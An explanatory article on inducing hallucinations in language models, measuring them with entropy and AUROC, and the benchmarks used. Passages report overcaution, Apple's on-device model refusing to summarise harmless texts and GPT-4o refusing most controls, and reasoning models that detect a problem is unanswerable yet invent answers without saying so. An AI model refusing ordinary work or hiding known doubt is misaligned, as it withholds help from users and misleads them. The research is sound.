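# Inducing hallucinations in language models and using entropy to compare model robustness

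## What the tests measure: invented answers and uncertainty

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on one. These models sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false or unsupported. To study this, researchers ask a model questions that are likely to draw out an invented answer and count how often one appears. They also use entropy, a quantity from information theory, to measure how widely the model's possible answers spread, on the reasoning that a model without the relevant knowledge will tend to answer differently from one attempt to the next.

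Medical researchers made up "Casper-Lew Syndrome" to test chatbots. One chatbot invented a description of it, calling it "a rare neurological condition" with fever, neck stiffness and headaches, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* (2025). If asked "What is Casper-Lew Syndrome?", a better model might reply that it has no information about a syndrome of that name. Or it might correct the premise by saying that the syndrome does not appear to exist and asking whether the user meant something else.

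Both of the better replies count as abstentions, which are replies that withhold an answer by refusing, stating ignorance or rejecting the question's premise. Jung and Gonen (2026) use roughly the same definition in *PhantomBench*, a set of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, and their examples show that real replies can be hard to classify. They asked several models for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", a name their software had assembled from pieces of real event names. Gemma 3 12B placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and supplied a second name for the disaster. Qwen 3 8B replied that no well-documented event of that name seemed to exist. Mistral 7B cautioned that the crash was not widely known, but then gave an exact date and airport for a collision involving a shuttle train.

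### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. In earlier research on text generation, it meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text, according to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Because a chatbot often has no source text, Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be checked against them. Faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the user's instructions, the supplied text or earlier steps in the same reply.

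Not every definition of hallucination includes factual errors. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. It gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. If a user asks this model in late 2024 for the most recent Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo instead of Paris. The answer is wrong but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to unify the competing definitions by treating hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that shows up in the output.

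In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to restrict the term "hallucination" to wrong answers given without any expression of doubt. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work.

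Asking about invented things avoids most of this argument. An unhedged description of the invented Casper-Lew Syndrome is a hallucination under all of these definitions, because it matches nothing in the world, has no basis in the training data (at least until that data includes articles about the test) and expresses no doubt. Jung and Gonen present this as an advantage of their benchmark, since any information about a thing that does not exist is a hallucination by definition.

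### Three sources of error

Hallucinations also differ in what produces them, and this matters more for entropy than the wording of the definition does.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "confabulations" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. The paper gives the example of a model asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein, KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions each time, the model sometimes answers G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, a different mutation.

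Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example with no correct answer in the mix. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. (Kalai and colleagues blame the habit partly on scoring rules that reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know".)

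Other errors come from false data. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team planted an invented eye condition, "bixonimania", on the web in two blog posts and two fake research papers. The papers were easy to recognise as fake, since the lead author's name translates as "lying loser" and the funding was credited to the Galactic Triad, as Osmanovic Thunström recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to excessive blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. A few months is short for a training run, so the chatbots may have found some of the false text through live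 web search. Either way, they were repeating a claim that somebody had written, and a model with such a claim in its data may well repeat it every time. Under the HalluLens definition, a false answer about bixonimania is not a hallucination if the training data supports it.

The remaining group is failures of reasoning. Huang and colleagues show a model solving 2x + 3 = 11. It subtracts 3 to get 2x = 8, divides by 2, and arrives at x = 3. The model had all the information it needed but got the division wrong. Models can also fail at counting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The right answer is 1. This case also shows that the groups overlap, because the failure was systematic (no trial was right) but the answer varied between trials.

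Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for arbitrary errors. A model that has learned a false claim from its training data, or that repeats a faulty step on every attempt, tends to make a confident error, which is a wrong answer given with low entropy, usually the same one each time.

Farquhar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues define "confabulation" differently, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. For Farquhar and colleagues, it is an arbitrary error. For Kim and colleagues, it is an error that no change to the question's wording, the instructions or the sampling settings will correct, and an error that some such change does correct is a "semantic illusion". The Sotorasib error disappears on some attempts, so it is a confabulation by the first definition and would be a semantic illusion by Kim and colleagues' definition. From here on, "confabulation" means an arbitrary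 error.

### From a prompt to a reply

A model can make arbitrary errors because it generates each reply through random draws instead of storing one fixed reply to each prompt. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the reply ends.

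Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has written "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12" and gives "C" a probability of 0.60, "D" 0.35 and everything else 0.05. Over 20 runs, about seven replies will name the wrong mutation, G12D, and they will read as smoothly as the correct ones.

Temperature is a setting, T, that changes how varied the draws are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

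qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, and qᵢ is the probability the software uses when it draws a token. At T = 1 the two are equal. At T = 0.5, four tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 change to roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, so the most probable token becomes more likely. At T = 2 they change to roughly 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16, which is closer to an even split. As T approaches 0, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches 1.

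A low temperature makes replies repeatable but not more accurate. In the Sotorasib example, a temperature near 0 gives "C" on every run, which hides that the model could also have answered "D". If "D" had been slightly more likely than "C", every run would have been wrong, and an arbitrary error would have looked like a confident one. Studies of uncertainty therefore often use two temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues measured entropy over answers sampled at a temperature of 1, and graded accuracy on a separate answer sampled at 0.1, which represented the model's best attempt.

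### Entropy

Claude Shannon's entropy puts a single number on how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm. The unit is then the nat. (Some papers use logarithms to base 2 and report bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) If one outcome is certain, H is 0. With n outcomes, H is largest when all are equally likely, and then equals ln n.

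If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the most likely token contributes 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.095 to the entropy. Each of the others contributes 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.150. The total is 0.39 nats.

The four tokens from the temperature example have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their contributions are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, and the total is 1.28 nats, not far below the maximum of 1.39 for four outcomes. These entropies are easier to interpret as e^H, the number of equally likely options that would produce the same entropy. This is about 1.5 for the three-token distribution and 3.6 for the four-token one.

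The formula works for any set of outcomes, such as the candidate tokens at one position (token entropy) or groups of whole answers that share a meaning (semantic entropy). Entropy also depends on temperature. The four-token distribution has an entropy of 1.08 nats after rescaling at T = 0.5 and 1.36 nats at T = 2, so an entropy figure means little without the temperature.

### Scoring an uncertainty score

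If entropy is a sign of error, wrong answers should have higher entropy than right ones. The usual check is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 means the score separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

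Four invented answers are enough to work it out.

| Answer | Graded as | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 1.28 |
| B | wrong | 0.39 |
| C | right | 0.60 |
| D | right | 0.20 |

There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. A scores higher than both C and D. B scores higher than D but lower than C. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. (A tie would count as half.) The pair of B and C is out of order because B is a fairly confident error.

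AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every entropy in the table would leave it at 0.75. It also doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. A model with a 5% error rate and one with a 50% error rate can have the same AUROC.

### Why measure both

The basic error measure in this field is the hallucination rate, the share of replies that graders count as hallucinations. Benchmarks differ in which replies they include in the total, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret the rate. Graders also need an answer key. Researchers who ask about an invented syndrome already know that it doesn't exist, but for a real question somebody must already have established the right answer. A doctor who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug has no answer key to check the reply against.

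Entropy is useful in practice because it can be computed without an answer key. Farquhar and colleagues compute it from the model's own outputs, without labelled examples of confabulations, and they intended it for new questions whose answers people might not know.

Entropy cannot replace the error rate. If three models each answered the Casper-Lew question ten times, the first might always reply "I know of no such syndrome", the second might describe the same imaginary brain disease every time, and the third might invent a different disease each time. Measured over the meanings of their replies, the first two would both have zero entropy, but their hallucination rates would be 0% and 100%. The third would also have a hallucination rate of 100%, but its entropy would be high, so entropy would detect the hallucinations only in that model. High entropy can also be harmless, as when a user asks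 for any French city and there are dozens of good answers.

A study that uses both measures goes through these steps:

1. Researchers write inducing questions, which are likely to make a model invent an answer. Some ask about things that do not exist and others about real facts that models seldom know. Matched control questions, with well-known true answers, catch a model that simply refuses everything.
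2. They vary the prompt, for example by slipping in a false detail, to see whether that pushes the model into error.
3. Human graders or a judge model (a language model that grades another model's replies) sort the replies, and the researchers compute a hallucination rate.
4. They compute token entropy from the model's probabilities, and semantic entropy from repeated answers.
5. They use AUROC to test whether high entropy really does go with wrong answers.
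6. They compare models on robustness, meaning how little a model's error rate rises when questions are misleading, reworded or repeated.

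## Writing questions that have no true answer

The simplest question for inducing a hallucination is about something that does not exist. Such a question fails if the name turns out to belong to something real, or if it looks so odd that any model would reject it. To avoid both problems, Jung and Gonen built the invented names in PhantomBench from pieces of real ones, then searched for each name in a very large body of text.

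### Building names from real parts

PhantomBench contains invented terms, such as names for diseases or legal concepts, and invented entities, such as a particular festival or election.

The software makes a term by replacing half of the words in a real one. Each replacement is either another real word or a blend of two. The software makes a blend by cutting each word at a common prefix or suffix, then joining the start of one to the end of the other. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

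To invent entity names, the software counts the two-word and three-word sequences in real names from one category. Frequent sequences serve as templates, such as "Methods in" for conferences and "Battle for" for historical events. Rarer sequences complete the templates, producing names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner".

Jung and Gonen then searched for every candidate in Dolma v1.7, a collection of web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedias with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They tried four capitalization patterns for each name and removed any with an exact match, which left 62,411. The paper's text divides these into 36,901 terms and 25,890 entities, which add up to 62,791. The entity categories in its table sum to 25,510, which gives the stated total, so 25,890 is probably an error. One medical dataset supplied 28,347 of the names, while only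 300 are invented natural disasters. The paper's averages give each category equal weight.

Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of 50 terms and 60 entities, some invented and some rare but real, on a five-point scale. Invented terms scored 3.89 for plausibility and real terms 3.50, while invented entities scored 3.71 and real entities 4.29. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a true difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small, and the raters barely agreed on which terms were plausible. They found the invented entities significantly vaguer than the real ones (2.64 against 3.62 for specificity).

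A search for exact matches can miss a real thing that people usually spell or phrase differently. Dolma's data also ends in 2023, so searching it cannot rule out anything named since then.

Some of the names have a fairly obvious meaning even though they don't appear in the corpus. For example, PhantomBench includes "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has read it sensibly. Under Jung and Gonen's grading rules, that reply counts as an abstention if the model presents it as a guess and as a hallucination otherwise. Their principle that any information about an invented thing is a hallucination works better for "Battle for Wagner" than for names like this one.

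Web search can also distort hallucination rates. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots now often search before they answer and abstain because they find no results. A low hallucination rate then reflects the search engine as much as the model. Search can also make the rate misleadingly high once somebody has written about the invented thing, as happened with bixonimania.

### Asking whether it exists and asking what it means

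Each name goes into four kinds of question. One asks directly whether the thing exists ("Does the term 'X' actually exist?"). The others ask for its meaning, its date or its place, and so take its existence for granted. Jung and Gonen count every reply that does not abstain as a hallucination. These are the rates for a subset of 1,060 invented terms, in per cent:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
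|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 55 | 32 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 | 16 |

Every model in the table hallucinates more when asked what a term means than when asked whether it exists. Gemma 3 12B often rejects a term when asked whether it exists, but defines similar terms when the question assumes they exist. Part of the gap may arise because "no" is a ready answer to an existence question.

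Presupposition cannot be the whole explanation, though. A question about a date presupposes just as much as a question about meaning, yet Llama 3.1 8B invented a date only 1% of the time. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place leaves less room for a plausible answer than a definition does. In line with this, models did worse on further questions about a term's etymology, uses and relation to other terms than on questions about dates and places. The pattern is also weaker for entities. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same hallucination rate, 29%, when asked whether an invented entity existed and when asked what it was.

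A model's result therefore depends on the type of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be at 3% on a test with only questions about whether terms exist, and at 35% on one with only questions about what they mean.

Larger models did not always hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on questions about the meanings of terms fell from 23% with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 8% with 14 billion, then rose to 14% with 32 billion. On questions about where an invented entity was or took place, the rate rose from 16% with 14 billion parameters to 43% with 32 billion. Training on a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, against 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral hallucinated more often than the general Mistral model it derives from (76% against 67%),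 and so did the legal model SaulLM (90% against 64%).

An abstention can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and checked their claims on the web. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about something related, and 11 of those 23 (17% of the 64) contained false information. For example, the Qwen 3 8B reply that doubted the "Delta Air train crash" went on to describe a Delta plane grounded in 2017 by a train derailment near Atlanta's airport, a claim that a reader would have to check separately. The benchmark counts abstentions that contain false information as successes, so its hallucination rates are somewhat too low.

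### Control questions

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest hallucination rates on the full PhantomBench (7% and 9%). They also tended to abstain more than other models when Jung and Gonen asked about common things, so their low hallucination rates were partly due to general caution.

*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UnknownBench, an early benchmark that pairs each set of unanswerable questions with a control set of answerable ones. One set has 2,078 questions about invented things such as animals, foods and medicines, and its control has 2,072 questions from the same templates about real ones. The paper subtracts the refusal rate on answerable questions from the refusal rate on unanswerable ones.

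Subtracting the refusal rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones can reverse a ranking. Mistral 7B refused slightly more of the unanswerable questions than GPT-3.5 did (53.8% versus 51.7%), but it also refused about twice as many of the answerable ones (17.5% versus 8.7%). The difference is therefore 36 points for Mistral and 43 for GPT-3.5. Llama 2 7B, before any training as a chatbot, refused 7.4% of the unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a question had an answer. GPT-4 did best, refusing 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones.

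Filling a template with a real name does not always produce a usable control. "Where was X discovered?" makes sense for an element but not for most legal terms. When models abstained on common things in PhantomBench, they often accepted that the thing existed but said it had no particular date or place. That may well be the right reply, so it would be unfair to count it as excessive caution. Controls should also use common things, because models treat rare real names much like invented ones.

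Even good controls only detect caution on the kinds of task they contain. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. But it refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts (18%), such as emails and news stories, while three similar models refused none.

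### False premises

A question can also be unanswerable when everything it mentions exists. "Why do penguins build their nests in treetops?" falsely assumes that penguins nest in treetops, but it contains no strange word that could signal the false premise to a model.

FalseQA, a dataset that Hu and colleagues published in 2023, has 4,730 questions. Half have a false premise, and the other half are answerable questions built from the same templates. UnknownBench includes FalseQA and adds a hybrid design, for which Liu and colleagues took 3,000 questions from an existing collection and used software to replace one random noun in each with an invented word. This takes little effort, but a question may still be answerable without the original noun. For example, "Who won the men's singles title at Wimbledon in 2016?" is still answerable if a nonsense word replaces "title". Liu and colleagues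 checked the questions by hand to confirm that each was answerable or unanswerable as intended.

A premise meant to be false may be partly true, or true in some place the question writer did not think of. It may also become true later. For example, if no woman has led an organisation, a question about the first woman to lead it has a false premise, but the premise becomes true once the organisation appoints one.

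Pandey and colleagues tested models on 110 questions with false premises, some of them about things that do not exist. Apple's model gave a confident answer to 69% and abstained on the rest. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 60% to 77%. Gemma 3 4B answered 26% of the questions confidently, Llama 3.2 3B 13% and Ministral 3B 7%.

In PhantomBench, Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 90% of the questions about invented medical terms. The two tests differ in subject and in counting rule, since Pandey and colleagues counted an answer only if the model also rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Each figure applies only to its own test, and comparing two models means little unless both are tested on the same questions and scored by the same rule.

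### Answers missing from a document

Businesses often use language models to answer questions about their own files. In this setting, an inducing question is one about a detail that the files do not contain.

Roig (2026), who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza AI, generated both the documents and the questions for *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*. Roig first filled a database with made-up facts, then used software to insert them into fixed document templates. Because the database lists everything in the documents, the software can identify what is missing. Some questions were about people or things that appear in none of the documents, and others were about an optional detail that a particular document lacks. A new random seed produces a new set of documents, so a model cannot have seen the test during training.

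Among 35 models with open weights, the best made up answers to 1.19% of these questions when the documents totaled about 32,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could handle the length exceeded 10%. A model that was good at finding facts could still often invent them. At the shorter length, Qwen3 235B got about 90% of all questions right but made up answers to 20% to 23% of the questions about missing information. The corresponding figures for GLM 4.5 were 97% and less than 2%.

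With real documents, a model may have learned the missing detail in training. If a researcher deletes a company's founding date from a report and the model still supplies the right date, the answer is a faithfulness hallucination because the report doesn't support it, but not a factuality hallucination, because the date is true. Using documents about made-up companies avoids this ambiguity.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) started with questions that models could answer from a passage and used language models to damage the question or the passage in graded steps, for example by removing the key fact, adding a contradiction or making a name ambiguous. The mildest edits left the question answerable, so those versions served as controls. GPT-4o wrongly answered only 4.3% of the seriously damaged versions, but it also wrongly refused more than 60% of the controls. The controls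 were deliberately a little confusing, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o refuses most ordinary questions.

A person who checked 180 items from each of the two RefusalBench datasets passed 93% in one and 88% in the other, which implies that roughly one item in ten was faulty. The paper's own example has a similar flaw. The undamaged question asks when the East India Company took control of India, and the expected answer is 1611, although the passage says that the company gained a foothold that year. A careful model might object that a foothold is not control, and it would be marked wrong.

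### Nonsense in professional language

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions that use real professional vocabulary in ways that make no sense. One is about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of parts of a board resolution. The questions cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and use 13 techniques for producing nonsense. Three judge models sort each reply into clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance.

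According to Arena, which hosts Gostev's account of the benchmark, rates of clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the spread is much wider than differences in general ability would suggest. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, is a very large model but scored 13%.

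All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to any question, sensible or not, would get full marks. The benchmark cannot distinguish such a model from one that objects only to nonsense.

What counts as noticing the nonsense is also unclear. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on the published replies, describes one in which Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the question about the board resolution. The model wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring framework around it. All three judges gave the reply zero. A search for set phrases, which gives only a rough count, found similar explicit language in 194 (6%) of the 3,242 replies that the judges had marked as accepting the nonsense. Ashita Orbis concedes that the scoring is defensible, because a user who receives a working framework for a meaningless quantity will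 probably use it.

Invented names leave less room for this dispute, because nobody can give the date of a train crash that never happened. By contrast, professionals often coin new measures, so a lawyer trying to be helpful might also propose a definition of "fiduciary intensity".

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models did badly on PhantomBench, even though they write out a long chain of working before they answer, which might have helped them notice that a question has no answer. DeepSeek-R1 32B hallucinated on 67% of questions about the meaning of invented terms, and GPT-OSS 20B, set to low reasoning effort, hallucinated on 55%. Jung and Gonen did not test the same models without reasoning training, so other differences between the models could explain the result.

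*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some concern events after the model's training or depend on personal opinion. Others leave out essential information, as when a user says a dog's prescription is 5 mg per kg and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. To make unanswerable maths and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues took standard exam problems and deleted everything before the final question.

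One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. It measured recall, which is how often a model abstained on questions where it should have. Reasoning training lowered recall by 24% on average. Recall fell even on maths and science questions, where the reasoning models are strongest, and they often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

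The chains of reasoning show that the models had often detected the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models expressed doubt more often there than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to state it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training rewards, which favour a definite answer. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that described when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often.

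It is less clear whether longer reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more problems, but its abstention stayed level on one dataset and fell on another. When Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for thinking, its refusal accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. On BullshitBench, reasoning lowered the score in 11 of 25 comparisons and raised it in 8, by Ashita Orbis' count. It tended to help Anthropic's models and hurt those from OpenAI and Google. The drop of 24% was measured on two models from early 2025, and the results for Claude suggest that other training can avoid it.

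PhantomBench does not show whether more reasoning reduces hallucination when GPT-OSS 20B answers questions about the places of invented terms. The model's hallucination rate fell from 73% at low reasoning effort to 44% at medium effort, but Jung and Gonen calculated the rate from finished replies alone, and at medium effort the model finished only 24.5% of its replies before it hit the length limit. As a share of all the questions, the medium setting produced 11% hallucinations (0.245 × 0.44), 14% abstentions and 75% unfinished replies. If the model had finished every reply, its hallucination rate could have been anything from 11% to 86%.

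Other tests also produce unfinished replies. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of 361 programming tasks, many of them impossible, a MiniMax reasoning model reached its output limit before finishing 28 tasks, including 8 of the 91 solvable controls. A test needs to count unfinished replies separately because they are neither hallucinations nor abstentions.

### A set of 200 questions

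These experiments suggest a procedure by which one or two people could produce 100 inducing questions and 100 controls in a few days.

1. **Invent 40 names.** Take real names from a field you know and recombine their parts. Search for each one on the web and in a specialist database, with variant spellings, and drop any that exist. Drop any with an obvious meaning too, such as a real drug followed by a real side effect.
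2. **Ask about details.** Spread the 40 names over questions about meaning, date, place and use. For each, write a control by putting a famous real name into the same sentence. If the control has no clear answer, change the template.
3. **Write 30 false premises.** Start from a question with a true premise and change one fact so that the premise becomes false. Keep the original as the control.
4. **Prepare 30 short documents about made-up people or companies.** Write one question for each. The control includes the full document, and the inducing version lacks the sentence with the answer. Check that no other sentence gives it away.
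5. **Have somebody else answer all 200.** This person can use the web but should not know which questions are controls. Rewrite any question where the answer differs from the one you intended.
6. **Run the test with web search off.** Start a new conversation for every question, so that the control does not give away the inducing version. Set a generous length limit and count unfinished replies separately.
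7. **Report the two groups side by side.** Give the hallucination rate on the 100 inducing questions and the refusal rate on the 100 controls.
8. **Keep the questions private.** Published questions can end up in training data or search results, so build a fresh set for each new round of models.

A set of this size can only detect large differences between models. If a model hallucinates on 30 of the 100 inducing questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%. For the 30 false premises alone, the margin at a 30% rate would be about 16 points either way, too wide to rank models by type of question.

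## Writing questions about facts that models seldom know

Researchers can also induce hallucinations by asking about real things that few texts mention, such as the size of a painting from a small gallery or who wrote a paper with six citations. These questions are closer to what people ask in practice than questions about invented names, but they are harder to score. Abstaining is always a good reply when the thing doesn't exist, but when it does, the model can be right, be wrong or abstain, and a model that always abstains is useless even though it avoids hallucinating.

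The question writer needs a reliable source of answers and a way to estimate how obscure each fact is. HalluLens uses Wikipedia for both.

### Fresh questions from Wikipedia

Bang and colleagues, who built HalluLens, divide hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, as when a summary contradicts the article it summarises. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and nothing in the input supports or refutes it. For intrinsic hallucinations they recommend three existing benchmarks. For extrinsic ones they wrote three new tasks:

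- PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 questions with short answers, such as who played flute on "Living in the Material World".
- LongWiki has 250 questions that need at least a paragraph. Software splits each reply into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented species, medicines, businesses, events and products.

Few companies publish their training data, so the first two tasks use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it.

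Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation, so that a model gains little from having seen an earlier set. For PreciseWikiQA, the software starts with 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages and sorts them into ten bands by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a reader could reach a page by following links:

C(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from page y to page x, and the sum runs over all other pages. If three pages link directly to x and four more reach it in two steps, x scores 3 + 4 × ½ = 5. Bang and colleagues use this score as a rough guide to how often a page's content appears in training data.

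The software then picks 500 pages at random from each band and one section from each page. A language model writes a question from the section and, in a separate step, answers it from the same section. If it can't, it writes another question. The software drops any question whose answer is longer than ten words. In a sample that Bang and colleagues checked, 97.2% of the answers were correct. Scores changed little between sets of questions, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs.

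These are the results for five of the 13 models, in per cent. The last column is the remainder after refusals and right answers.

| Model | Refused | Wrong, as share of attempts | Right, as share of all | Wrong, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57 | 27 | 32 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57 | 56 | 19 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 45 | 53 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14 | 85 | 13 | 73 |

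GPT-4o gave the most correct answers, but it was wrong on 43% of all questions, compared with 12% for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest wrong answers of the five models only because it attempted so few questions. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-4o was.

Bang and colleagues left the five most obscure bands out of LongWiki because too many refusals would have made the long answers hard to assess. Even so, Wikipedia supported only 71% of GPT-4o's claims and 38% of Mistral Nemo's. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, since a Wikipedia page doesn't contain everything known about its subject.

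### Questions from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a person and a place of birth. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikidata, a knowledge graph with about 118 million entries. Its software picks an entry at random, with some balancing between types such as people, businesses and paintings, then chooses three facts about it and puts them into a template. The paper's example is a request for an overview of Robin Williams in about 200 words, including his occupation, place of birth and children.

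To grade each reply, the software first compares it with a description of the entry from Wikipedia and labels it an abstention, a hallucination or "aligned", which means roughly that the reply is about the right subject. It then checks the three requested facts in the aligned replies.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave aligned replies to 38.8% of the questions. But Llama abstained on 31.2% and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. Among the questions each model answered, Llama hallucinated on 43.6% and Gemma on 60.2%, which narrows the gap from 29 points to 17.

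The two models seem to have about equal factual knowledge and to differ mainly in how they respond when they lack it. Even in the aligned replies, each model got 52% of the requested facts wrong. The first stage of grading is fairly rough, since it agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time.

Larger models were much better at recognising the subject. Excluding abstentions, 55% of replies from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the first stage, compared with 12% from the larger commercial models. The share of wrong facts in aligned replies fell less, from about 52% to 27%. A large model's error is therefore more likely to be a wrong detail in a reply about the right subject, which is harder for a reader to notice.

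KGHaluBench's overall accuracy score gives an abstention one point out of a possible three, so GPT-OSS 20B, which abstained on 56% of the questions, got roughly 19 of its 29 percentage points by not answering.

### Long answers with citations

HalluLens and KGHaluBench test models on one question at a time. In real conversations, users ask follow-up questions, and an early mistake can affect later replies. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in programming.

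Most of the legal questions come from an existing collection. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have 5 to 30 citations and half have more than 1,000. The medical questions come from published guidelines, such as those of the British health body NICE. The programming questions ask for code or software libraries in Python, R, Scala or Elixir.

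After each of the first two replies, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, for three turns in all. The model under test is prompted to cite a source for each factual claim. A judge can then check long answers by looking up each source and seeing whether it supports the claim.

For law, research and medicine, the grading works like this:

1. A language model extracts claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to it. The researchers sample up to five from each reply.
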